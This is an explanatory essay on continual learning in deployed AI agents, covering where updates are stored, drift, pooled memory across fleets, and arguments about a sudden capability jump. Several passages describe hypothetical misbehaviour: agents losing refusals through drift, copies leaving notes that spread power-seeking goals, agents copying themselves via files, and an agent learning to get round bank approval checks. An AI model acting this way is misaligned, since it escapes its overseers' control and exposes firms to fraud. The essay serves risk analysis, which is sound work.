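# Sudden risk from on-the-job learning in deployed AI agents

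## What it means for a deployed AI agent to learn on the job

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task step by step. It reads files, runs other programs and uses the results to choose its next action. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and keep accounts. Agents mostly learn little that lasts from this work, because developers finish training the underlying model before release and don't change it until the next version. Continual learning, or on-the-job learning, would change that. It means any learning after release through updates that last beyond the session. Some researchers fear that one advance in it could make every working agent more capable, and more dangerous, almost at once. Others expect such learning to come slowly, in narrow areas of work and where people can see it happening.

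### A correction that does not last

Suppose a bookkeeping agent at a small firm receives a 12,000-euro bill for a year's insurance on Monday and books the whole sum as a cost for January. The firm's accountant points out that the policy runs for twelve months, so the books should show 1,000 euros in each. The agent corrects the entry. When a second annual premium arrives an hour later in the same session, the agent spreads it correctly. On Tuesday the accountant opens a new session, a third annual premium arrives, and the agent again books all of it in January.

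The mistake comes back because of how developers build language models. A model is a network of units, and each connection between them has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights begin as random numbers, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and training adjusts them gradually until the network responds usefully to its inputs. The developer then stops training, which leaves the weights fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reduces the usual sequence to four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Safety testing relies heavily on the freeze, because it means that testers examine the same model that customers later use, and that their findings hold until the developer ships another version. Developers do gather feedback from users and train on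 it, but they do this separately from the live service. This produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that they can test before anyone relies on it.

The weights did not change between the first bill and the second, so Monday's second premium needs another explanation. A model also responds to the text in its context window, which holds the instructions, the conversation and the documents of the current session. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes an agent's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities that a model with weights θ gives to each possible next step in context c. During Monday's session, c contained the accountant's remark. On Tuesday c began afresh, and θ still had not changed. Anything the agent carries from one day to the next must be in its weights or its context.

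### What counts as continual learning

*Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses persistence to define learning after release: something from the work must go back into the system and change what happens later. A model may spend a long time trying and comparing answers to a question, but the system is usually unchanged once it has replied. A single session that ran for months would be a borderline case, since a lesson only has to last as long as it is useful.

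*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, puts the idea into a formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ again stands for the weights and s for whatever the agent keeps outside them, such as notes. The experience available at step n is e, which in the bookkeeper's case consists of the bill, the wrong entry and the accountant's objection. U is the procedure that turns the experience into a change, and it may alter the weights, the stored material or both. If the agent's weights are frozen, U changes only the stored material, and the result is (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). All seventeen combinations of model and agent software in the exam's main comparison, in October 2026, worked this way.

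Some sources use the term more narrowly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves it for changes to the weights, which excludes products that look up earlier chats. Transformer likewise compares a chatbot with saved notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The distinction matters when correcting errors, because an operator can delete a bad note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad habit from the weights. The broad usage is more useful for assessing danger, though, because an agent that follows a wrong rule gives the firm wrong accounts whether the rule is in its notes or its weights.

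An agent is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, which is close to a yes-or-no matter. How effectively it learns depends on three conditions, each a matter of degree. The updates must be constant, so quarterly revisions would hardly qualify. The agent must gain useful knowledge or skill efficiently, unlike a bookkeeping agent that needs four hundred corrections about insurance premiums. And it must learn without seriously damaging its existing abilities.

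Researchers call that damage catastrophic forgetting. Work from 1989, which *Continual Learning Exam* takes as the starting point, showed that successive rounds of training could overwrite what a network had learned earlier. A network uses the same weights for tax entries and insurance premiums, so an adjustment that improves its handling of one may worsen its handling of the other. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures the loss by taking a system's accuracy on each earlier task at the end of all training, subtracting its accuracy just after it learned that task, and averaging the differences. If the bookkeeping agent got 90% of tax entries right in March and 60% in June, after three months of insurance lessons, its score on that task is minus 30 points. Agents that learn through text can forget too. In the same study, a method that rewrites a model's instructions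 raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain when it moved on to biology.

A network may also lose its safety training, because developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting the same weights that later training changes. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) examines services that let customers train a model further on their own data, and attributes the loss of safety that follows to catastrophic forgetting. Techniques designed to prevent forgetting left the models more resistant to attack than ordinary further training did, with both harmless and deliberately poisoned customer data. The models had only two to seven billion weights, so the result is better evidence that forgetting causes the loss of safety than of how the largest models would behave.

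### Where an update can land

An agent has five parts that can hold a lasting change: the weights, the context window, a memory bank, the software around the model, and the tools. The accountant's correction could go into any of them, and the choice affects the resources needed to teach the lesson, how reliably the agent retains it, and who can read it.

If the provider trained the model overnight on Monday's exchange, the agent would spread the premium on Tuesday without a reminder, and the lesson would take up no room in the context. But updating the weights is expensive, and Mirtaheri and colleagues warn that an update that helps with one task can hurt others. Engineers often limit the damage by freezing the original network and training a small add-on, which Transformer likens to a sticky note in a cookbook. An add-on also lets one firm's agent change while the base model stays the same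 for everyone else.

The operator could instead paste Monday's conversation into the context window at the start of Tuesday's session. This requires no training and takes effect immediately. But the window has a fixed size, and by autumn the remark about insurance would have to share it with hundreds of others, each of which adds to the cost of running the model.

A memory bank addresses the lack of space by keeping material outside the model until the agent needs it. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe one that their own company builds, which they tested on simulated requests from bank customers. At the end of each conversation, the agent learns whether it succeeded, and in some runs it also receives the correct sequence of actions after a failure. It then writes a single when–then rule and stores it in the memory bank, which the agent can search in later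 conversations. The bookkeeper's rule would be "when a premium covers a year, then spread the cost over twelve months." With both kinds of feedback, the agents solved more tasks, but a rule helps only if the agent searches the memory bank and the search returns that rule.

The software around the model, which developers call the scaffold, determines when to call the model, in what order and with what checks. The firm's programmer, or the agent itself, could add a step that halts every bill above 5,000 euros to check what period it covers. That check would run even when the model alone would have missed the problem. The agent could also write a tool, such as a small program that takes a premium and two dates and returns the monthly entries. Hou and colleagues cite an agent named Voyager that similarly writes pieces of code, stores them in a library and reuses them in new tasks. However, a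 faulty tool repeats its fault in every entry it processes.

Many researchers call everything outside the weights the harness. Hou and colleagues compare weights, external memory and context, and find a trade-off. Lessons stored further from the weights take fewer resources to write and are easier to read, but there is less room for them and the agent recalls them less reliably. A lesson can also move from one place to another. The survey describes a method, SKILL0, that first collects skills in an external library and then trains the model until it has absorbed them. A rule that the accountant could read in a file in March might therefore exist only as changes to the weights by June.

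### What makes one learner riskier than another

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* sorts learning agents by whether their updates are bounded or unbounded, legible or inscrutable, and individual or shared. It treats each distinction as a scale, with most real systems somewhere in between.

A bounded update can move the agent only a limited distance from the version that testers examined. If the bookkeeping agent keeps its lessons in a notes file of at most fifty lines, the operator can restore the tested agent by deleting the file. If the provider trains the weights every night with no limit on the total change, the agent can end up arbitrarily far from the tested version, even though no single night changes much. This gradual movement away from tested behaviour is called drift. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates it with a coding assistant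 whose users sometimes object when it refuses a request. Most of them have honest reasons, so updates that reward user satisfaction teach the assistant to comply when users object, and after thousands of exchanges it refuses far less than it did in testing. A bookkeeping agent that at first declined to pay bills without a purchase order could likewise come to pay them.

As one remedy, the initiative proposes a drift bound, a maximum distance from the tested state, with automatic retesting once the agent exceeds it. This distance could be measured with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to the same outputs. Hou and colleagues report research in which the amount of forgetting depended on this divergence. However, an average of this sort can miss a rare but expensive change. An agent that handles 9,999 bills as before and pays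 the next one to a fraudster has barely moved by this measure. The fifty-line file has a similar weakness, because one of its lines could be an instruction to pay anything marked urgent.

An update is legible if a person or a monitoring system can read its content. The insurance rule is legible when it is written in the notes file. If the same rule were spread over millions of slightly altered weights, an auditor would have to infer it by sending the agent test bills and watching how it handled them. Legibility depends only partly on whether an update is stored as text or weights. Some memory banks store strings of numbers taken from inside the model, and according to the essay, even these may correspond to identifiable passages of text. A small firm will not read twenty thousand plain-language notes, even though they are readable in principle.

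With individual memory, what the agent learns at one firm stays there, while shared memory makes it available to other copies. The store that Tablan and colleagues built is shared, so every agent connected to it can use what any one of them writes, whichever model it runs on. Pooling means combining the lessons of separate copies so that all of them benefit. At its widest, it would cover the deployed fleet, meaning all the copies of an agent in use at one time. Monday's correction would then improve every customer's accounts, but if another accountant had wrongly insisted that the owner's holiday flights were business travel, that mistake would spread to every customer's accounts too.

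The deeper concern in the essay is that goals could spread between copies in the same way as accounting rules. A copy that had come to seek long-term influence would have a motive to leave notes that push other copies toward the same goal, whereas most other goals would give it no such motive. All the risks in the essay become much more severe when updates are unbounded and inscrutable, and opaque memories shared among many copies also increase them. The essay generally favours text-based learning, but it notes one disadvantage, which is that files are easy to copy. An agent whose experience is stored entirely in files could set up duplicates of itself elsewhere without anybody having to steal the weights.

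### What would count as a discontinuous jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures the size of a jump in technological progress as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to reach the new level, minus the years that actually passed. In the worked example in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and was growing by two units a year, and a new development has now raised it to 800. The trend would have needed 100 years to add those 200 units, but it took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group records discontinuities of more than ten years and counts those of more than 100 as large. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that clearly passed the 100-year mark on at least one measure, along with 53 smaller or less certain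 ones. This shows that large jumps happen, but the list can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to contain them.

The answer also depends on the measure. Suppose the bookkeeping agent got 78% of entries right a year ago and 80% today, and in six months a better way of learning lifts it to 96%. Measured by correct entries, it gains sixteen points against a trend of two a year, or eight years of progress in half a year. That is a discontinuity of seven and a half years, too small for AI Impacts to record. Measured by errors, the trend was a fall of about 9% a year, from 22% of entries to 20%, and the new method cuts them to 4%, which is a discontinuity of about 16 years. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every measure of AI ability, because none has units of equal size, as a thermometer does.

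A jump also differs from a steeper trend, which forecasters can account for in their predictions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of such acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability. The time a jump takes matters too. If 95 years of progress at the earlier rate arrives over five years, companies and regulators have time to react, but they may not if a much smaller jump takes a weekend. In the dispute over learning agents, a discontinuous jump is therefore a rise far above the earlier trend that happens too quickly for institutions to respond.

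Learning on the job may make an agent more useful, more dangerous or both. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes two ways that learning after release could cause concern. It could give a model new capacities, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack, or it could change what the model tends to do with the capacities it has. The bookkeeper's improvement from 80% to 96% accuracy would help the firm a good deal and endanger hardly anyone. If the agent stopped asking for approval before paying new suppliers, its accuracy would stay the same but the firm would be open to fraud. Some lessons would make an agent both more useful and more dangerous. An agent that worked out how the bank's approval system operates could process payments faster and could also get round the checks. How much harm it could do would still depend on its permissions, since the same knowledge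 matters far less in an agent that can only draft payments for a person to approve than in one that can send money.

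## The argument that one advance would upgrade every deployed agent at once

In a June essay for his podcast (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the case for a sudden jump. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to rewrite transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays, and he rated their work five out of ten. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. The models did not improve this way, and anything a model learned about his taste in one session was lost by the next.

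Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A pupil tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave, and the teacher writes down what went wrong. The next pupil, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No amount of editing will make the notes good enough, and Patel thinks the same is true of models that carry only text from one session to the next. He thought that if AI progress had stopped that June, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared.

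The same reasoning led Patel to expect a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models once they could learn on the job. When a bookkeeper works out how to treat insurance premiums, only that bookkeeper learns it, but copies of a model could work in thousands of different jobs and combine what they learned, so that one AI would in effect be learning every job in the economy. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". An intelligence explosion usually means AI systems in a laboratory designing ever better AI systems, but in Patel's version the algorithms could stop improving once the models could learn, because further gains would come from the work itself. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, though he expected weak early versions to give plenty of warning.

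Some of Patel's readers thought he had overrated forgetting as an obstacle. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, answered that Patel could have put dozens of worked examples into the context window, or had the agent write comments in its code explaining the reason for each improvement. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reprints, thought other weaknesses limited agents more on most useful tasks. In programming, he argued, agents at the time did worse than people given three hours for a task, usually because the agents got confused or were poor at acting on their own. If Greenblatt was right, a cure for forgetting would have added less value in 2025 than Patel supposed, but would add more once the other weaknesses were gone.

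In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel expects the rewards for being ahead to grow, because the best model attracts the most demanding work and improves further by learning from it. He also expects pressure to release models sooner. By his account, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. With fixed weights, a company loses some months of sales from such a delay. If models learned mainly from use, it would also lose four months of lessons, and a competitor whose model was worse at release could use that time to catch up.

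Companies still hold models back. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased internal models, the newest well ahead of anything it sold. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, also reported that the company's chief executive had postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks to work on safety. This doesn't refute Patel, since the disadvantage he describes would begin only when models learned from their users. But his prediction concerns a choice that no leading developer has yet had to make under those conditions.

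### From value to danger

Patel's 2025 essay is mostly about what AI would be worth. Knoche (2026), in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, starts from the same gap but raises a safety problem. He observes that a leading model has two kinds of memory that exceed any person's. Its weights hold much of what humanity has written, and its context window can hold a 300-page book in perfect detail, but nothing in the context window gets stored in the weights.

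Knoche expects that connecting the two memories would produce a step change in general ability and, at the same moment, undermine existing safety work, because so much of that work relies on frozen weights. He is especially concerned about changes in how a model categorises things. Suppose the bookkeeping agent refuses to hide income from the tax office. After a year of work with aggressive accountants, it may class the same entry as a deferral, which is an ordinary request. The agent would still refuse if it recognised that the entry hid income.

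Because of that coincidence, Patel's point about value is also a point about danger. A sudden gain in ability would be easier to manage if the old safety tests still described the model, and a gradual loss of safety would be less difficult to handle in a weak model. Patel accepts the part about safety. By 2026 he was writing that nearly all alignment techniques, meaning methods for making AI systems behave as intended, deal with frozen weights.

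Knoche's evidence that the advance may be near consists mainly of two Google designs. Titans adds a small network that changes its own weights while the model reads, storing surprising information. Hope extends the idea to most of the model, with some parts changing quickly and others slowly. In one experiment, a model had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few written sources. An ordinary model that worked from its context lost much of its Manchu when it had to learn Kalamang, while the version with three levels of changing weights kept nearly all of it. The largest Titans model tested had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model 1.3 billion, far fewer than commercial systems have, and Knoche says the methods may not scale. A commenter on his essay suggests that the designs might already be good enough and that what is missing is training data in which somebody fails,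 gets feedback and improves. Such data is rare in books but common in the working records of deployed agents.

### The argument in five steps

Patel's and Knoche's essays together yield an argument with five steps:

1. One advance gives AI agents an effective way to learn from their work.
2. The advance quickly reaches agents that are already at work.
3. Developers pool the lessons, so that every copy has what any copy has learned.
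4. Pooled experience becomes broad ability faster than people and institutions can respond.
5. That ability is dangerous, because the agents' goals have shifted as they learned or because safeguards have fallen behind.

Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the clearest support for step 1 in his reply to Patel. He thought forgetting was the kind of limitation that lasts until somebody finds a trick to remove it. His precedent was reasoning models, which developers train through trial and reward to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Patel drew the opposite lesson from them. He argued that the method looks simple in hindsight, but by his count it took two years to get from GPT-4 to the first reasoning model. Mowshowitz put the time from a working idea to a finished system at about four months. The two figures are compatible, and together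 they suggest that developers can take a long time to find a method and then deploy it quickly.

Reasoning models, the most recent comparable advance, also made the overall trend steeper. Knoche cites measurements by METR, a group that tests AI systems, of how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months over six years. From 2024, as reasoning models arrived, it doubled every four to five months. Knoche suggests that continual learning could produce a similar change. The steeper the trend, the larger an advance must be to count as a discontinuity. If task length doubles every four and a half months, an advance that made it eight times longer overnight would be worth a little over thirteen months of progress. AI Impacts records a discontinuity only when an advance is worth at least ten years of progress, which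 at this rate would require task length to grow about a hundred-million-fold. A much smaller gain could still outpace regulators, which is why step 4 refers to how fast people can respond.

The steps can fail separately, with different results. If lessons are never pooled, every agent still improves, at roughly the speed of a trainee. If step 1 happens in instalments over several years, each instalment reaches the working agents separately, and none brings much of a shock. Step 5 can be true even if no agent's goals change. For example, a firm may have given its bookkeeping agent access to the bank's approval system when the agent couldn't have found a way round the checks. If the agent later learns how, it still has that access.

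### Agents already in place

Steps 2 and 3 depend on a fleet overhang, the stock of agents already at work that a new learning ability could improve without further rollout. The term adapts "hardware overhang," which writers on AI risk use for a situation in which the world has already built far more computing power than its best algorithms can use. If someone then finds a better algorithm, AI can advance as fast as the existing chips allow, with no wait for new factories.

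A fleet overhang also consists of something built in advance that a discovery could suddenly make more useful, but it consists of deployed agents rather than unused chips. Unlike an unused chip, an agent at work already has permissions, connections to other software, a daily supply of real tasks and people who correct its mistakes. A company would need months or years to arrange all that for a new product. However, the owner of a data centre can put its chips to a new use without asking anyone, whereas a bookkeeping agent's experience includes its customer's accounts, and the customer may object to a new use of them. The two kinds of overhang also depend on each other, because a fleet's work keeps its chips busy and learning from that work requires spare computing power.

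Many agents are already deployed. In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its platform for monitoring and controlling agents, since the platform's launch in May. The figure is only a rough guide to the size of any one fleet. It counts registrations, and a registered agent may sit idle or run many sessions at once. It also includes agents built with the tools of many companies, including Salesforce, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. An advance at one developer would directly improve only the agents that run on that developer's models. The figure excludes agents not registered with Microsoft.

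How quickly an advance reaches deployed agents depends on where the model runs. Most commercial agents call a model on the developer's own servers, so the developer can replace it for every customer without changing anything on the customers' machines. An agent that runs on a downloaded copy of the weights keeps the same model until its owner installs a new one.

### What a day of work adds up to

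Suppose that a million agents run on the same model, which is a fiftieth of Microsoft's figure, and that each works eight hours a day. Together they gather

1,000,000 × 8 = 8,000,000 hours of experience a day.

A person who works forty hours a week for fifty weeks works 2,000 hours a year, so the fleet gathers 4,000 working years of experience each day. Without pooling, each agent gains eight hours a day and would need 250 working days to collect one year of experience, which the pooled fleet collects in its first few seconds of work.

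The fleet's eight million hours of work a day contain far fewer hours of lessons, because most work repeats other work. If a thousand copies of the bookkeeper each meet an annual insurance premium on the same day, the fleet learns something from the first correction and almost nothing from the other 999. Suppose that 99% of the fleet's hours repeat what some other copy has already met, leaving 80,000 hours of new material. In many of those hours, nobody tells the agent whether it did well, and it can't tell for itself. Greenblatt lists reliable self-checking as one of two abilities in which AI systems were worse than people, the other being how much they learn from each experience. If the agent gets usable feedback on a quarter of the new material, 20,000 hours remain. Even with 99.75% of the experience removed, the fleet still learns in a day what would take one worker ten years.

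Hours are also a poor measure of skill. People and organisations tend to improve quickly at first and then more slowly, and a common way to model this is to assume that errors fall by a fixed proportion each time experience doubles. Suppose that proportion is 20%, and that the bookkeeping agent gets a fifth of its entries wrong after its first eight hours. If it works alone for a year, its experience doubles eight times and its error rate falls to about 3.4%. With 20,000 pooled hours, its experience doubles eleven times in one day and its error rate falls to 1.6%. The full eight million hours would bring the rate down to 0.2%. On these assumptions, pooling shortens a year of improvement to less than an hour, but the thousands of working years after that lower the error rate by only a few percentage points. The calculation also assumes that all million agents are bookkeepers. If they were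 spread evenly over a thousand occupations, each occupation would get 20 useful hours a day, about half a working week.

This arithmetic therefore supports a rapid gain in ordinary competence better than it supports a leap beyond human ability. Patel's claim that one AI would learn every job also requires that lessons from one occupation help in others. His August essay gives a reason to doubt that pooling will be as easy as the arithmetic suggests. He writes that merging every user's separately updated weights back into the main model may be harder than updating them, though he expects developers to manage it in time. Until they do, an advance in learning could make deployed agents less alike, since each would learn from different experience, and he predicts more variety among AI minds.

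However, some incentives favor shared learning. Knoche points out that a provider saves money by serving thousands of users from the same weights, and he expects learning in the weights to appear first where a company can calculate an update once and share it among many users. Patel expects developers to get the necessary data by offering cheaper service to customers who let a model train on their sessions, and perhaps by refusing the best models to those who don't.

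### What a lesson might cost

Greenblatt tested step 4 most directly in his reply. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and expected developers soon to train models with 10²⁷, or roughly 3,300 lifetimes' worth. If an algorithm could learn as much from each experience as the best human learners, using the same amount of computation as the brain, a developer could give one model thousands of lifetimes of learning in a single training run. The result ought to be vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt inferred instead that either AI will go on learning less from each experience than people do, or it will match them only by using far more computation per experience. In the second case, he wrote, Patel's explosion might not be rapid.

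His figure for training runs now needs correcting. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. At that level the comparison gives at most about 330 human lifetimes, a tenth of Greenblatt's ratio. Kaplan's statement covers most of the models but not all, and Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public evidence, notes in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Nesov guesses that the company's next big run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would reach Greenblatt's figure a year or two later than he claimed.

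The correction barely affects Greenblatt's argument, because he said in the same reply that with human-level learning even 10²⁶ operations would presumably produce a very superhuman system. It is, however, a reason not to use the size of a training run to measure how far AI can go. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in ability, though he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. His claim about algorithms makes it more plausible that a new way of learning could matter a great deal without a larger data centre. Step 1 also requires such gains to come from something close to a single discovery rather than hundreds of small ones, which is a separate question.

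Greenblatt's estimate also gives a figure for the computation needed to learn from the fleet's experience. Spread over thirty years, 3 × 10²³ operations come to about 10¹⁸ an hour. At that rate, learning from all eight million hours would take about 10²⁵ operations a day, a tenth of a training run at Anthropic's threshold. If AI needed a hundred times as much computation per hour of experience as the brain, the total would be about ten such runs every day, which would stop the explosion or slow it drastically.

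A sensible developer wouldn't have the system learn from the repeats, however. Learning from only the 20,000 useful hours, with a hundred times the computation the brain uses, takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of one run. The daily total would again exceed two full runs only if learning took around ten thousand times as much computation as the brain uses. The computation required is therefore a strong objection if the system must study everything to find what is new, but a weak one if it can pick out the useful hours with little computation. It could easily find an accountant's correction this way, but not a mistake that nobody noticed.

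### Where the learning would happen

Patel imagines AI learning in the workplace. Others expect the decisive learning to happen inside AI companies, before deployed agents are involved. If they are right, less of the danger would depend on those agents.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes an invented company, OpenBrain, whose models never quite finish training. By January 2027, a model called Agent-2 gets new weights every day, after training on material produced by the previous day's version. The company also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, and it trains the model on a growing collection of games, programming problems and research exercises. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, described in a reply to Patel how this kind of training would develop. A developer would add a round of training each week, and eventually each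 day, with a rising share of data from real jobs. The early version would be clumsy, but better methods would replace it within months. He gave even odds that this kind of flexible learning would arrive by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expected AI programmers to speed up the research.

Kokotajlo's account is faster than Patel's, but it has no single moment when learning switches on. It also makes step 3 almost automatic, because a company that trains one shared set of weights each night on everybody's work has no separate versions to merge. The scenario's compute forecast has held up less well. It gave an early form of Agent-2 10²⁸ operations in late 2026, more than a hundred times what Anthropic says it used for most of its models that year. Those models include some of the most capable in the world, so the error is better evidence that the scenario overestimated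 the compute needed for a given level of ability than that it overestimated how capable models would be.

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes three phases. In the first, AI matches people at AI research. In the second, it improves itself rapidly inside a data centre and produces an algorithm that learns from as little experience as a person needs, or less. AI learns thousands of ordinary jobs only in the third.

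Forethought argues that a learning method perfected on simulated tasks could also work on real ones. It says people who doubt this confuse a trained network with the procedure that trained it. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the AlphaZero training procedure mastered both games. Similarly, human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people have used it for string theory. Once such a procedure exists, people could supply the data. If a thousand workers in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in every job.

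Forethought acknowledges several delays. Existing expert human work will help less once AI surpasses the experts, and new techniques will arrive without the millions of articles and programs from which AI learned the old ones. Forethought thinks these problems are unlikely to more than double the length of the middle phase. It is more concerned that firms will keep their data to themselves, since their competitors may soon benefit from any methods they share. It expects payment to settle many such cases. In others, it expects exclusive arrangements, under which the AI would learn from one firm and work only for that firm. These arrangements protect the firm, but the AI would learn more slowly than if many firms pooled their data. Overall, Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the laboratory phase.

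On this account, the fleet overhang matters less than Patel's essay implies. The most abrupt change happens in a building that ordinary customers never see, and recordings of human workers can supply much of what the deployed agents would have supplied. Even on the optimistic timetable, change in the wider economy takes months, which is very fast for a labour market but long enough for a government to notice.

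Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that the laboratory phase would produce general ability. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies have little for their models to practise on. Programming is the exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs the internet has descriptions and advice, and he compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A system that learned twice as much from each example would be no better at these jobs, because it would have no examples of the work to learn from.

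Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. A laboratory would have to judge its progress by tests, and tests mislead. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept on a well-known benchmark. Some information also doesn't exist until somebody acts, such as whether customers will buy a product that no one has yet offered them. He argues that the same problem affects continual learning, because researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

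Forethought has a partial answer. The researchers it imagines would develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones and check it against a few real jobs. That seems enough to choose between two learning algorithms, but less clearly enough to produce one that can handle a hostile negotiation or a failing factory. Reed offers more argument than measurement, and admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

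Reed's position is also less reassuring than it may seem. He expects broad ability to come only through slow and expensive deployment, but part of that work is already done, because organisations have registered tens of millions of agents. The agents still lack a good way to learn and their customers' permission to use what they see. If both arrived together, these agents would supply the practice that Reed says a laboratory can't.

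The wait for results would still slow the agents' learning. A million agents may collect 4,000 working years of experience in one day, but none of them can learn that day whether a customer will renew a contract in June, and adding copies doesn't shorten the wait. Skills that depend on such outcomes could improve only as fast as the outcomes arrived, however thoroughly the copies pooled their lessons. Programming and breaking into computers both give results in seconds. In *AI 2027*, the exercises that teach Agent-1, the model before Agent-2, to write software also make it a good hacker. The limit that Reed describes would therefore delay an AI that is learning to run a company much more than one that is learning to attack the company's network.

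## Whether on-the-job learning is one ability or several, and how well 2026 systems do it

Step 1 treats on-the-job learning as one missing ability that a single advance could supply. Patel's example of saxophone pupils makes this plausible, because pupils can learn to play only by practising, however good their written notes are. For a model, the equivalent of practice would be a change to the weights. But if on-the-job learning consists of several abilities that improve at different speeds, the advance will come in stages.

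### How much of a job resembles the saxophone

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks on-the-job learning is an attractive problem that the field doesn't need to solve. Transformer quotes his prediction that developers who simply keep scaling their systems will get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the related argument that long context windows and good documentation can substitute for changing a model's weights.

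The saxophone is hard to learn from notes because playing depends on movements that nobody can fully describe, and Patel's pupil had never held the instrument. Bookkeeping is easier. For example, the rule about annual premiums fits in one sentence, and a model that already knows accounting can apply it at once. But a bookkeeper's sense that an invoice looks wrong is harder to write down. The dispute is therefore partly about how much of ordinary work people can put into words, and partly about how skilled the reader of the notes already is.

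In *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Knoche argues that a model learning from its context probably only recombines concepts it already has, while changes to its weights could form new ones. If so, there may be a limit to how much notes can improve an agent. An agent with excellent notes might handle every kind of bill it had seen and still be no better at a kind it hadn't.

By December 2025, Patel had moved toward a gradual view. He compared continual learning to learning from examples in the context window, which OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have improved since. He expected an early version that would count as continual learning, followed by years of further work before it matched a person. Vladimir Nesov also thinks early versions may be shallow. A shallow learner might remember where a firm files its invoices but not get better at accounting.

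### The forecasts for 2026

People at Anthropic were more optimistic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

By early December 2026, most of the on-the-job learning that had reached customers was stored as text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could store information about a user and read it back later, and work agents such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex kept memories and skill files. The closest thing to learning in the weights was at the coding company Cursor, which retrained its models every few hours on live use. Douglas's forecast therefore looks wrong, unless a good set of notes counts as a satisfying solution. Amodei's remark is harder to judge because he gave no date and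 didn't say what the evidence was.

Researchers outside the company had been more cautious. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution, which implies that more than one advance is needed. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said that to learn as people do, a system would have to collect its own training data from arbitrary experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and take in new information without overwriting old. He thought Google's work on Hope addressed only the last of these, and only in part. The Titans and Hope models that Google had tested were also at least several hundred times smaller than its Gemini 3 Pro, which has an estimated trillion weights.

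### Three questions and five tiers

Hou and colleagues sort methods by when a system's abilities change, which part of the system holds the change, and what drives the update. In classical research, learning happened in a training stage before release, the weights held the result, and gradients drove the updates. A gradient measures how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors. Researchers usually computed gradients from data that had already been collected.

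A model can change in pre-training, when it absorbs large amounts of text; in post-training, when its developer teaches it to follow instructions and complete tasks; or at inference time, while people are using it. The change can be in the weights or in the harness, which the survey divides into memory, skills and protocols (rules for how the agent behaves and interacts). An update can be off-policy, meaning the model learns from examples produced elsewhere, or on-policy, meaning it learns from its own attempts. Some updates use no gradients, as when an agent rewrites its own instructions.

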